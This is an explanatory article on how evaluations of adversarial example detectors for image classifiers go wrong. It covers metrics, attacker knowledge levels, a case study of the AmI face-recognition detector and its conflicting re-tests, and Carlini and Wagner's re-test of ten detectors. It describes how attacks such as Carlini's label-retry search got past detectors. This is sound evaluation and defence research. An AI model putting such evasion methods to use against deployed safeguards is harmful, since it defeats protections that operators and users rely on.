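# How Evaluations of Adversarial Example Detectors Go Wrong: Case Studies and the Standards They Support

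## How adversarial example detectors work and how their performance is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning classifier give a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier at the time, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Speech, text and computer-security systems have the same weakness (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*), but researchers have studied it most closely on images.

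Building classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly proved hard, so many researchers turned to detecting the altered inputs and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. A detector is a procedure that accepts or flags each input to a classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and got adversarial examples past every one. Researchers have kept proposing new detectors since, usually with a headline figure for the share of attacks they catch. That figure depends on the images, attack and threshold the researchers chose, and on what they let the attacker know.

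### Distances and the perturbation budget

Given a classifier f and an image x with true label y, an image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label f should output. Targeted attacks are considerably harder, so their success rates cannot be compared directly with those of untargeted attacks.

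Two distances recur. If v₁, v₂, … are the changes to the individual pixel values, then

- L2 distance = √(v₁² + v₂² + …), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change;
- L∞ distance = the largest |vᵢ|, that is, the biggest change to any single value.

A grey image has four pixels with brightness values 100, 120, 140 and 160 on a scale of 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 103, 116, 140 and 160. The changes are 3, −4, 0 and 0, so the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the L∞ distance is 4. L0, a less common measure, is the number of changed pixels, which here is 2. An L∞ budget of 8 would allow this change and larger ones, up to a change of 8 in every pixel, which would give an L2 distance of 16.

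Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which turns a budget of 8 into 8/255, or about 0.031. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, call this the typical L∞ budget for small colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Such an image contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker changes each input by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output increases by ε·m·n. The L∞ distance is ε regardless of the number of inputs, but the change in output grows with n, which is in the thousands for images.

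### What detectors look at

Some detectors are second classifiers trained to tell clean inputs from attacked ones. Their input may be the image itself or the activations inside the original classifier.

Other detectors run a statistical test. Kernel density estimation, one of the methods that Carlini and Wagner re-tested, measures how close an input's activations in the network's last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label. The detector treats an input with a low density as suspicious.

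A detector can also compare two predictions. One of Qin and colleagues' detectors reconstructs the image from the network's internal representation, classifies the reconstruction, and flags the input if the two labels disagree. A detector can similarly blur the image, classify it again, and compare the labels.

Some detectors examine a sequence of inputs instead of one input at a time. They store past queries and flag a new query that is too close to earlier ones. This can catch attackers who cannot see inside the classifier, because they often have to send it many near-copies of one image.

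Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, sort detectors by whether the designer trained them on adversarial examples or on clean inputs only, a distinction that cuts across these kinds. Training on adversarial examples ties the detector, at least to some degree, to the attack that produced them.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute a score and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a detector gives every input a score from 1 (ordinary) to 4 (most suspicious), and a tester runs it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. Suppose also that the attack failed on 100 of the attacked images, meaning that the classifier still labels them correctly.

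| Score | Clean | Attacked, classifier wrong | Attacked, classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 500 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 220 | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 800 | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Let the tester flag scores of 3 and 4. Then:

- False positive rate = flagged clean inputs ÷ all clean inputs = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.
- Detection rate = flagged adversarial examples ÷ all adversarial examples = 720 ÷ 900 = 80%.
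- Joint success rate = attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts ÷ all attacked inputs = 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18%.

The detection rate depends on which attacked images are counted. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those that fooled the classifier, so the denominator is 900. A tester who counted all 1,000 attacked images would get 760 ÷ 1,000, or 76%, for the same detector on the same data.

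The joint success rate measures how often an attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector. It equals the attack's success rate against the classifier times the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). This rate can be low even when the detection rate is also low. If an attack fools the classifier on only 100 images in 1,000 and the detector misses 90 of those, the detection rate is 10%, but the joint success rate is only 9%. Qin and colleagues report this quantity as the "Undetected Rate". *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports it at a fixed false positive rate. Its SR@5 is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector flags 5% of clean inputs.

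Moving the threshold changes everything at once. Each row below is an operating point, meaning a threshold together with the rates it gives.

| Scores flagged | False positive rate | Detection rate | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 1% | 55.6% | 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 20% | 91.1% | 8% |

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input, with a tie counting as half:

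AUROC = P(adversarial score > clean score) + ½ · P(scores equal).

In the invented data, each of the 500 adversarial examples with score 4 scores higher than 990 clean inputs and ties with 10. Counting a tie as half a win, that gives each one 995 wins. Adversarial examples with scores of 3, 2 and 1 have 970, 875 and 400 wins each. The total is 500 × 995 + 220 × 970 + 100 × 875 + 80 × 400 = 830,400 wins out of 900 × 1,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.923. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

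AUROC is a reasonable metric for ranking two detectors in the laboratory, but a deployed detector has to run at a single threshold. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports AUROC to separate a detector's quality from the choice of operating point, and *GraphRectify* (2026) makes it the primary metric for similar reasons. However, four-fifths of the ROC curve's horizontal axis lies at false positive rates above 20%, where few people would run a detector. The invented detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.923 but misses 44% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%.

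Plain accuracy is a worse measure because, as Carlini and Wagner note, a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or worthless. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a detector reaches 60% if it catches a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, or if it catches all of them but also flags 80% of clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Some papers use a looser limit. *Learning to Verify* (2026) calibrates its threshold to a 5% false positive rate, which could produce far more false alarms than detected attacks in a service where attacks are rare.

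### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker attacks the classifier without regard to any detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. An attacker with full knowledge also has the detector's parameters.

The common label "white-box" doesn't distinguish knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues separate the two, which matters because an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know the detector exists, often has every weight of the classifier. Authors can therefore truthfully report white-box attacks when nobody has attacked their detector.

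Passing the oblivious test is weak evidence that a detector will pass the harder ones. An oblivious attack searches only for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so it may never find those that the detector also classifies as normal, even where they are plentiful. A detector-aware attack includes the detector's score in its objective.

Carlini and Wagner tested one detector at all three levels, using images of handwritten digits. Grosse and colleagues had built the detector by retraining the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs.

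- The oblivious attack did badly. The detector flagged 98.5% of the examples and the network labelled half of the rest correctly, which leaves a joint success rate of about 0.75%.
- With full knowledge the attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 on the undefended network to 2.26.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker trained a copy on separate data and attacked that. The examples carried over to the real detector 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3 against 5.1 for an undefended network.

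The distances are important here because this attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It looks for a nearby example that works, so a good defence would have sharply increased the distance.

A detector that fails against an oblivious attacker also fails at the other two levels, because a better-informed attacker can always run the simpler attack. It is less certain that a detector that withstands a full-knowledge attack will withstand less-informed attackers. They would fail if the best possible full-knowledge attack failed, but testers can only try the attack they managed to build, which may have failed because it was flawed.

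### Recurring attacks and datasets

Most of the attacks below use the gradient of the classifier's loss L, which shows the direction to change each pixel to increase L.

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Takes one step of full size: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | Repeats smaller FGSM steps, clipping the result to stay within the budget |
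| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Works like BIM from a random starting point, often with several restarts |
| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | Changes a few influential pixels by a large amount |
| Carlini-Wagner (CW) | Minimises the distance plus a penalty that vanishes once the wrong label wins by a chosen margin |
| AutoAttack | Runs two PGD variants and two other attacks with fixed settings, and counts the worst case |

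PGD's reputation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is appealing because it needs no tuning. However, AutoAttack targets classifiers, and Bryniarski and colleagues observe that automated attacks like it are difficult to apply to detectors.

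Most of the test data comes from three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck and airplane. ImageNet has much larger photographs, commonly sorted into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes.

### When a detector fails under another configuration

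A configuration is everything a tester holds fixed in one test: the dataset, classifier, attack, hyperparameters, threshold, software and the attacker's knowledge. A detector fails under another configuration when changing one or more of these makes it perform well below what its authors claimed. Its detection rate may fall sharply at the same false positive rate, it may need a higher false positive rate to catch as many adversarial examples, or the joint success rate may rise.

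Some variation in a detector's performance across attacks is normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), one detector on one CIFAR-10 classifier has an AUROC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against FGSM, the simpler attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on PGD examples still performs strongly on four other attacks. The detector in *NCCR* (2025) has only modest results on JSMA unless its training data include JSMA examples, which the paper attributes to JSMA concentrating its changes in a few pixels.

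Whether a drop in performance counts as a failure depends on what was claimed for the detector. When Carlini and Wagner moved two of the detectors from MNIST to CIFAR-10, the detectors had a 40% false positive rate at a 70% detection rate, which makes them useless in practice. But their designers had never claimed that they worked on CIFAR-10. The result shows that the MNIST figures are not evidence about adversarial examples in general, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong for MNIST.

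## Three conflicting evaluations of the detector Attacks Meet Interpretability

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) is a detector for face recognition systems, and three papers report seemingly incompatible results for it. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, reported that it catches 94% of adversarial examples. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reported a detection rate of 0%. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-ran the detector and got low or high detection rates depending on one hyperparameter, β.

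The first two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues counted single attacks, while Carlini counted photographs. The 2025 re-test is harder to interpret because some of its figures changed between runs in ways that β cannot explain.

### How AmI works

Tao and colleagues built AmI around VGG-Face, a neural network that identifies the person in a photograph from a list of more than 2,500 people. An attack changes the network's answer but usually leaves the eyes, nose and mouth looking the same, so Tao and colleagues inferred that the new answer must depend on neurons that respond to something people don't notice. AmI therefore runs a second version of VGG-Face, with the neurons tied to facial features strengthened and the others weakened. If the two versions identify different people, AmI flags the photograph.

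The two networks either agree or disagree, so AmI has no score or threshold. Its hyperparameters set the operating point by controlling how much the second network differs from the first.

To find the neurons for a feature such as the nose, Tao and colleagues took ten photographs and edited faces in two ways:

- They pasted other people's noses into the photograph and kept the neurons whose activation changed by more than the median for their layer.
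- They pasted the photograph's nose into other people's faces and kept the neurons whose activation changed by no more than the median.

"Attacks Meet Interpretability" calls the neurons that pass both tests attribute witnesses. Each feature has fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer, although the layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons. Both tests are necessary, because the false positive rate rose from 9.91% to 20.41% with the first test alone and to 30.61% with the second alone.

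The second network then adjusts the activations layer by layer. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in a layer, and let min be the smallest of them (Tao and colleagues don't define min, but this is the natural reading). A neuron that is not a witness and has an activation v above μ becomes weaker:

v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(α·σ)) · v

A witness with activation v becomes stronger:

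v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(β·σ))) · v

Tao and colleagues set α = 100, ε = 1.15 and β = 60. Their ε is a strengthening factor, not the perturbation budget, and it boosts every witness by 15%. The second term adds a further boost that grows with the activation but stays below 100%. A smaller β makes this boost grow faster, and a smaller α means more weakening.

For a witness two standard deviations above the minimum, the formula gives these multipliers:

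| β | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.18 |
| 19 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.48 |

These differences can compound because the network repeats the adjustment layer after layer. Weakening has a smaller effect at the default setting, where a non-witness neuron two standard deviations above μ loses only 2% of its activation.

In the pooling layers, AmI also crops the edges of the non-witness neurons' activation maps and stretches what remains back to full size, for instance from 28 × 28 to 24 × 24 and back. The formulas leave this step out, but Tao and colleagues count it as part of weakening. Because α = 100 does so little to a typical neuron, the cropping may cause much of the effect, but they didn't test it separately.

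### The original results

Tao and colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples for each of seven attacks. Two make visible changes to the photograph, adding either a patch or a patterned pair of glasses. The rest are FGSM, BIM and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limit the L0, L2 and L∞ distance respectively. The team ran each of the five targeted attacks with two choices of target label, which gave twelve detection rates. These range from 0.85 to 1.00 and average 0.94.

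For comparison, they ran the detector that Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which smooths an image or reduces its colour depth and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught 55% of the same attacks, with a false positive rate of 23.32%.

Tao and colleagues report a false positive rate for AmI of 9.91% on the VGG Face dataset and 8.97% on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity faces. Ma and Ye are therefore wrong to object that the test set contained only adversarial examples and that the evaluation overlooked false positives. Their mistake may come from the released code, because Tao and colleagues' code page lists a folder of attack images and mentions no clean test images.

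A false positive rate of 9.91% is high for a face recognition system, since it means flagging about one ordinary photograph in ten. The evaluation's more serious flaw is that all seven attacks were oblivious. Tao and colleagues also didn't state a perturbation budget or what the attacker was assumed to know.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted *Attacks Meet Interpretability* in 2018 as a spotlight, a distinction for the top 3% of submissions. In their reviews, none of the three reviewers asked for an attack designed to evade the detector, and one noted that they were not an expert on adversarial methods.

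### Carlini's attack

Carlini ignored the second network when he built his adversarial examples. For each photograph he did the following:

1. Choose a wrong label at random.
2. Build a high-confidence adversarial example for that label, using only the original network.
3. Check whether the second network gives the same wrong label.
4. If it doesn't, start again.

This worked on every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts. Carlini kept to an L∞ budget of 0.01, which Tao and colleagues had given him privately. That is about a third of the usual 8/255.

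The median also allows a rough estimate of how often AmI caught a single attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of getting through, then a median of 25 means that (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, so p is about 2.7%. AmI would therefore have flagged about 97% of attempts, which is very close to the detection rates of 0.97 and 1.00 that Tao and colleagues report for the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The estimate is rough because some photographs are surely easier to attack than others, but it suggests that the two papers describe much the same behaviour, with a joint success rate of around 3% per attempt and 100% per photograph.

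I think the count per photograph is the better measure of security here, and it has support in the literature.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends scoring each input by the most successful attack on it, and Carlini's retries effectively do this. AmI's code is public, so an attacker can try label after label on a private copy and submit only the image that passes. Counting each attempt separately is more relevant when the attacker has no copy and must send every attempt to a live system. Half of such attackers would set off 24 or more alarms before one of their images passes.

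Carlini's result has two limits. He calls the attack oblivious, and it does build each image without regard to AmI, but the attacker must be able to learn whether AmI accepted the image, which is slightly more information than a strictly oblivious attacker has. The attack is also untargeted, so it succeeds if the image is given any wrong name. An attacker trying to pass as one particular person couldn't keep switching labels, and Carlini makes no claim about that case.

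### The re-run at the default β

Ma and Ye used the released code and data in Caffe, the software framework for which Tao and colleagues first wrote AmI. At β = 60, AmI detected the patch attacks at rates of 0.19 and 0.40, where Tao and colleagues had reported 0.97 and 0.98. The other attacks in the comparison showed large drops too. Ma and Ye then varied β and recovered every published figure, but with different values for different attacks. (Ma had posted *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), an earlier report that also found AmI highly dependent on its hyperparameters, and withdrew it nine days later.)

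The table shows these results alongside those of an experiment from the original paper, in which Tao and colleagues tried strengthening and weakening separately. The target label is either the first label in the list ("first") or the one after the correct label ("next").

| | Patch, first | Patch, next | Glasses, first | Glasses, next | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening only (2018) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
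| Weakening only (2018) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Full AmI (2018) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Full AmI, β = 60 (2025) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| β that recovers the 2018 figure | 8 | 8 | 19 | 16.5 | 12 | 14 |

Ma and Ye attribute the gap to β, but β appears only in the strengthening formula. In 2018, weakening alone caught 94% and 97% of the patch attacks, so a faithful re-run should have caught most of them at any reasonable β. Instead, all six 2025 figures fall between those for strengthening alone and those for weakening alone.

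One explanation is that weakening, or the cropping that goes with it, didn't work properly in the re-run. Another is that the 2018 figures for weakening are wrong. Strengthening may also have cancelled some of the effect of weakening, though the 2018 results show the opposite. Testing each half of AmI separately would have helped to settle this, but Ma and Ye don't report doing so. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had already asked why strengthening alone did so badly on patches and glasses when weakening did well.

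Ma and Ye go further and conclude that the published detection rates came from adjusting β. Their evidence is weak, because if the detection rate rises smoothly as β falls, some β will reproduce almost any figure above the one at β = 60. They used five different values of β to match six numbers, so the match was close to guaranteed. Someone tuning β to each attack would also have had little reason to stop at a detection rate of 0.85 for glasses, when a lower β would probably have detected more. Tao and colleagues say instead that they chose ε and β on 100 clean images that weren't in the test set.

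Even so, Ma and Ye couldn't reproduce the original numbers at the published setting with the released code, and that remains unexplained.

### Tuning a hyperparameter separately for each attack

If the detection rates in the 2018 paper really had required a different β for each attack, they would belong to five different detectors. A user could run only one of them, and would have to choose it without knowing which attack had produced a given image.

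A user who picked the lowest value, β = 8, might catch more of the glasses attacks than at β = 19. But stronger adjustment also makes the two networks more likely to disagree about ordinary photographs. Each tuned detection rate has its own false positive rate, and Ma and Ye report none of them. The original paper's false positive rate of 9.91% is for β = 60, so it can't be paired with a detection rate obtained at β = 8.

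Tuning of this kind can be hard to spot, since a researcher may do it just by fitting and testing a detector on the same attack. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, observe that researchers generally validate detectors by assuming a single, implicitly known attack. They propose testing each detector against several attack strategies.

Results tuned to one attack can still be useful if the paper labels them as such. Xu, Evans and Qi include a row called "Best Attack-Specific Single Squeezer", which reports the result of whichever single image transformation worked best against each attack. The row shows how well one transformation could do if the defender knew the attack in advance. Even then, the best one caught only 18.75% of successful FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 and 55% of successful BIM examples.

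Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, report both situations. In their main tests, they chose hyperparameters on held-out examples of the same attack. In a separate test for unknown attacks, they chose all settings on FGSM and applied them to the other attacks. The second test is much closer to what a deployed detector faces. The equivalent for AmI would be to choose one β on data separate from the test set, then report all twelve detection rates and the false positive rate at that β.

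### What happens at β = 5

Ma and Ye also revisited Carlini's attack. They used his code to generate 6,705 Carlini-Wagner examples and ran AmI on them at β = 60 and at β = 5. Their results sort the inputs by whether each network gave the true label:

| Original network | Second network | AmI | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepts | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Flags | 10 | 4,948 |
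| Wrong | Right | Flags | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | Accepts | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong label | Flags | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flags all 1,320 inputs that the original network misclassifies, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs (92%) that the network classifies correctly. At β = 60, it flags 10 of the 13 misclassified inputs and only 10 of the 4,251 correctly classified ones (0.2%).

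At β = 5, the second network's output differs from the original network's on almost every input because so much strengthening has nearly destroyed its ability to recognise faces. It identifies the right person for 437 of 6,705 inputs (6.5%), compared with 4,245 of 4,264 at β = 60.

At β = 5, AmI does slightly better than flagging inputs at random. Randomly flagging 92% of inputs would have missed about 107 of the 1,320 misclassified inputs, while AmI missed none. But few people would use a detector that rejects nine in ten of the inputs the classifier classifies correctly.

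Ma and Ye call the 4,948 cases false positives, which isn't quite right, because these inputs are failed attacks on the original network, not clean photographs. Xu, Evans and Qi avoid this confusion by reporting successful and failed adversarial examples separately from legitimate images. Given the 92%, the false positive rate at β = 5 is probably very high, but Ma and Ye didn't test clean photographs at that setting or at any other tuned β.

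The two columns also describe different experiments. Changing β affects only the second network, so the original network should make the same errors in both runs, but it makes 13 in one and 1,320 in the other. The totals differ by 2,441 inputs. If the smaller run used a subset of the larger one, the original network got 1,307 of the omitted inputs wrong, an error rate of 54%, compared with 0.3% on the inputs common to both runs.

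Ma and Ye write only that 4,264 of the attacks "were carried out successfully". They can't mean that these attacks fooled the original network, because it classified 4,251 of the 4,264 inputs correctly. Perhaps the missing inputs caused a software error, or something besides β changed between the runs.

An error rate of 0.3% is also far too low for a working Carlini-Wagner attack with full access to the network. One possible cause is a mismatch between versions of VGG-Face. Carlini says he didn't want to work in Caffe, while Ma and Ye tested in Caffe, so the code may have built the images on a different copy of the network than the one they tested. Whatever the cause, the detection rate at β = 60 comes from 13 inputs, of which 10 were detected. That is 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 95%.

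### Selecting test cases by their outcome

Ma and Ye then retested the three inputs that AmI had missed at β = 60, this time using β = 5. AmI flagged all three, which Ma and Ye describe as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's experimental conditions.

Three detections out of three are weak evidence that the detector works when it flags nearly everything. A detector that flags 92% of inputs, whether or not they are adversarial, has a 0.92³, or 78%, chance of flagging all three.

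The comparison figure has a different problem. Ma and Ye report that AmI detected none of the three at β = 60, but they had picked inputs for which both networks gave the same wrong label. AmI accepts an input whenever the networks agree, so its detection rate on these inputs had to be 0%. Any detector tested only on its own misses would score 0%. AmI detected 77% of all the misclassified inputs in the same run.

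The test also doesn't show that AmI at β = 5 would withstand Carlini's attack. The three inputs got past one version of the second network, and there was no particular reason to expect them to get past another. Carlini's method would involve a new search against the β = 5 version, trying labels until the two networks agreed, and Ma and Ye didn't run that search.

They also accuse Carlini of evaluating AmI only on cases that it missed, and they are partly right. He kept trying until an image evaded detection, so all the images he ended up with are misses, and the detection rate on them is necessarily 0%. In the version of the paper on his website, Carlini describes the examples in his figure as "selected".

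But the evidence against AmI comes from the search. Carlini reports that it succeeded 100% of the time, so he didn't discard any photographs on which it failed, and he gives the median number of attempts. A reader can estimate from these two figures how many attempts AmI caught. Ma and Ye's three cases don't allow a similar estimate, because Ma and Ye selected them after AmI had flagged the other ten misclassified inputs. Carlini could still have been clearer. He doesn't state how many photographs he attacked, and "0% true-positive rate" is a confusing way to describe a detector that probably stopped 97% of individual attempts.

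### Operating systems and software frameworks

Ma and Ye's last finding is that AmI's performance depends heavily on the operating system and the software framework. They report these results for misclassified inputs:

| Environment | Misclassified inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, Caffe | 4 | 0 |
| Mac, PyTorch | 4 | 2 |
| Windows, PyTorch | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are too small to support the claim. Linux and Mac together have two detections in eight inputs. If the environment made no difference, both detections would occur on the same system 43% of the time by chance.

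Even the count for Windows is uncertain. Ma and Ye score one input there as a miss, but they list its label as 1550 from the original network and 1559 from the second. AmI should have flagged it because the labels differ, so either one of the labels is a misprint or the correct count is three out of three.

The design also makes it hard to say what caused any difference. The Linux setup differs from the other two in both operating system and framework. Tao and colleagues wrote AmI for Caffe and added a PyTorch version later, so changing the framework also changes the program. Ma and Ye acknowledge that the ready-made VGG-Face models for the two frameworks differ in accuracy.

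Only Windows and Mac use the same framework. Some of their inputs appear to come from the same photographs, but the original network doesn't always label them the same way. It correctly identifies person 202 and person 441 on Windows but misidentifies both on Mac. AmI doesn't affect those labels, so the difference must lie in the images, the model or the way the software loads them.

The same calculation can give slightly different results in different computing environments, because computers round numbers as they calculate and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Usually this doesn't matter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the outputs of 87,840 models on different makes of hardware and finds discrepancies for 0.2% of the models on AMD and 0.4% on Intel. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), five phones classified the same photographs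 with the same model, and the instability in their predictions was only 0.64%. The likely cause was the way each operating system decoded JPEG files, since the instability disappeared with PNG images.

Larger differences can arise between frameworks. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) examined images that the network ResNet-20 labelled differently in two other frameworks, TensorFlow and CNTK, and compared the outputs of every layer. The gap grew from layer to layer until the final labels differed. Because the study selected images on which the frameworks disagreed, it shows how a disagreement develops but not how common it is.

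AmI may be more sensitive to small numerical differences than an ordinary classifier, because its verdict depends on the labels of two networks and a change in either one can reverse it. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that such differences are harmless when the leading label wins by a wide margin but can change the answer when the margin is narrow. Many adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two labels, where the margin is narrow.

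A proper test of this would use the same model weights and decoded pixel values in every run, change only the operating system or only the framework, and include hundreds of clean and adversarial images. If the verdicts still differed, comparing activations layer by layer could show where the two systems begin to differ.

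## Choosing test data and attacks

Ma and Ye got different results for AmI on the same photographs and attacks. Other detectors have failed when the photographs or attacks changed. A detector that can't detect adversarial examples in general can still score well by picking up an artefact, which is a side effect of how the dataset was made or of how one attack computes its changes.

### The 2017 re-test of ten detectors

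Much of the early evidence comes from Carlini and Wagner, who re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They wrote their own versions of seven detectors because the code was not public. Their classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of clean MNIST digits and 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Several of the designers had tested only on weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Carlini and Wagner used the targeted L2 version of their own attack, which looks for a nearby image x′ that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label t:

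minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The term ℓ(x′) is the highest score among the other labels minus the score for t. It stops falling once t is ahead by a margin κ, so κ = 0 gives images that the classifier only just gets wrong, and a larger κ gives confident errors. A search over c keeps the change to the image small, because the label doesn't change if c is too low, and the image ends up further from the original than necessary if c is too high.

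The table shows how nine of the ten detectors performed against the oblivious attack. It omits the tenth, which feeds the classifier only an image's main components, because Carlini and Wagner started with the full-knowledge attack on that detector.

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class in the classifier | 98.5% detected | 70% detected at a 40% false positive rate |
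| A second network that sees the image | 98% detected | 70% at 40% |
| A second network that sees hidden layers | – | 81% at 28% |
| Principal components of the image | Works | No detectable difference |
| Principal components of hidden layers (first stage) | 62% at 37% | 56% at 40% |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Fails with 100 images | Fails with 10,000 images |
| Kernel density | Works | Fails |
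| Random dropout of neurons | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| Blurring | 80% no longer fool the classifier | – |

Carlini and Wagner don't state the false positive rate where the table gives only a detection rate, although they ask other researchers to report it. They conclude that six of the ten detectors are much less effective than people had believed, even when the attacker doesn't know a detector exists.

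### Border pixels in MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the detector that uses principal components of the image. Principal component analysis rewrites a 784-pixel digit as 784 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the pixels. The first component captures as much of the variation among the training images as one number can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains, so the last components capture almost none of it. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images had unusually large values in these last components.

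Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result on MNIST. For each component j they computed its average size over N images,

S(j) = (1/N) · Σ |component j of image i|,

once for clean digits and once for adversarial ones. The two sets matched on the early components and differed substantially on the late ones, so a detector could separate them.

They traced the cause to the black borders of MNIST images. MNIST centres each digit on a larger black grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. Because these pixels hardly vary, the analysis pushes them into the last components. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images.

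The attack is not bound by this convention and changes pixels wherever a change helps. Adding 0.01 to a pixel in the middle of a digit, where clean values range from 0 to 1, is hard to notice, but adding 0.01 to a border pixel produces a value that clean digits almost never have. The detector was in effect checking whether the border had been changed. A much simpler rule could do the same by flagging any image with a non-zero value in a pixel that is zero throughout the training set.

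CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so they lack the border found in MNIST images. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the border can leave it unchanged.

The border can't explain all of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, because they also detected FGSM and BIM examples on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as Wiyatno and colleagues note. The choice of attack may explain these detections. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 distance of only 0.169. An FGSM attack with the usual budget of 8/255 moves the image about 1.74, or ten times as far, and could easily leave traces that the smaller change doesn't.

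### Detectors that worked on digits and failed on photographs

The kernel density detector, by Feinman and colleagues, also worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. If the classifier gives an input x the label t, the detector computes

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training images s in X_t, the set with label t. Here h gives the activations of the last hidden layer and σ controls how close a training image must be to count. Low values are suspicious.

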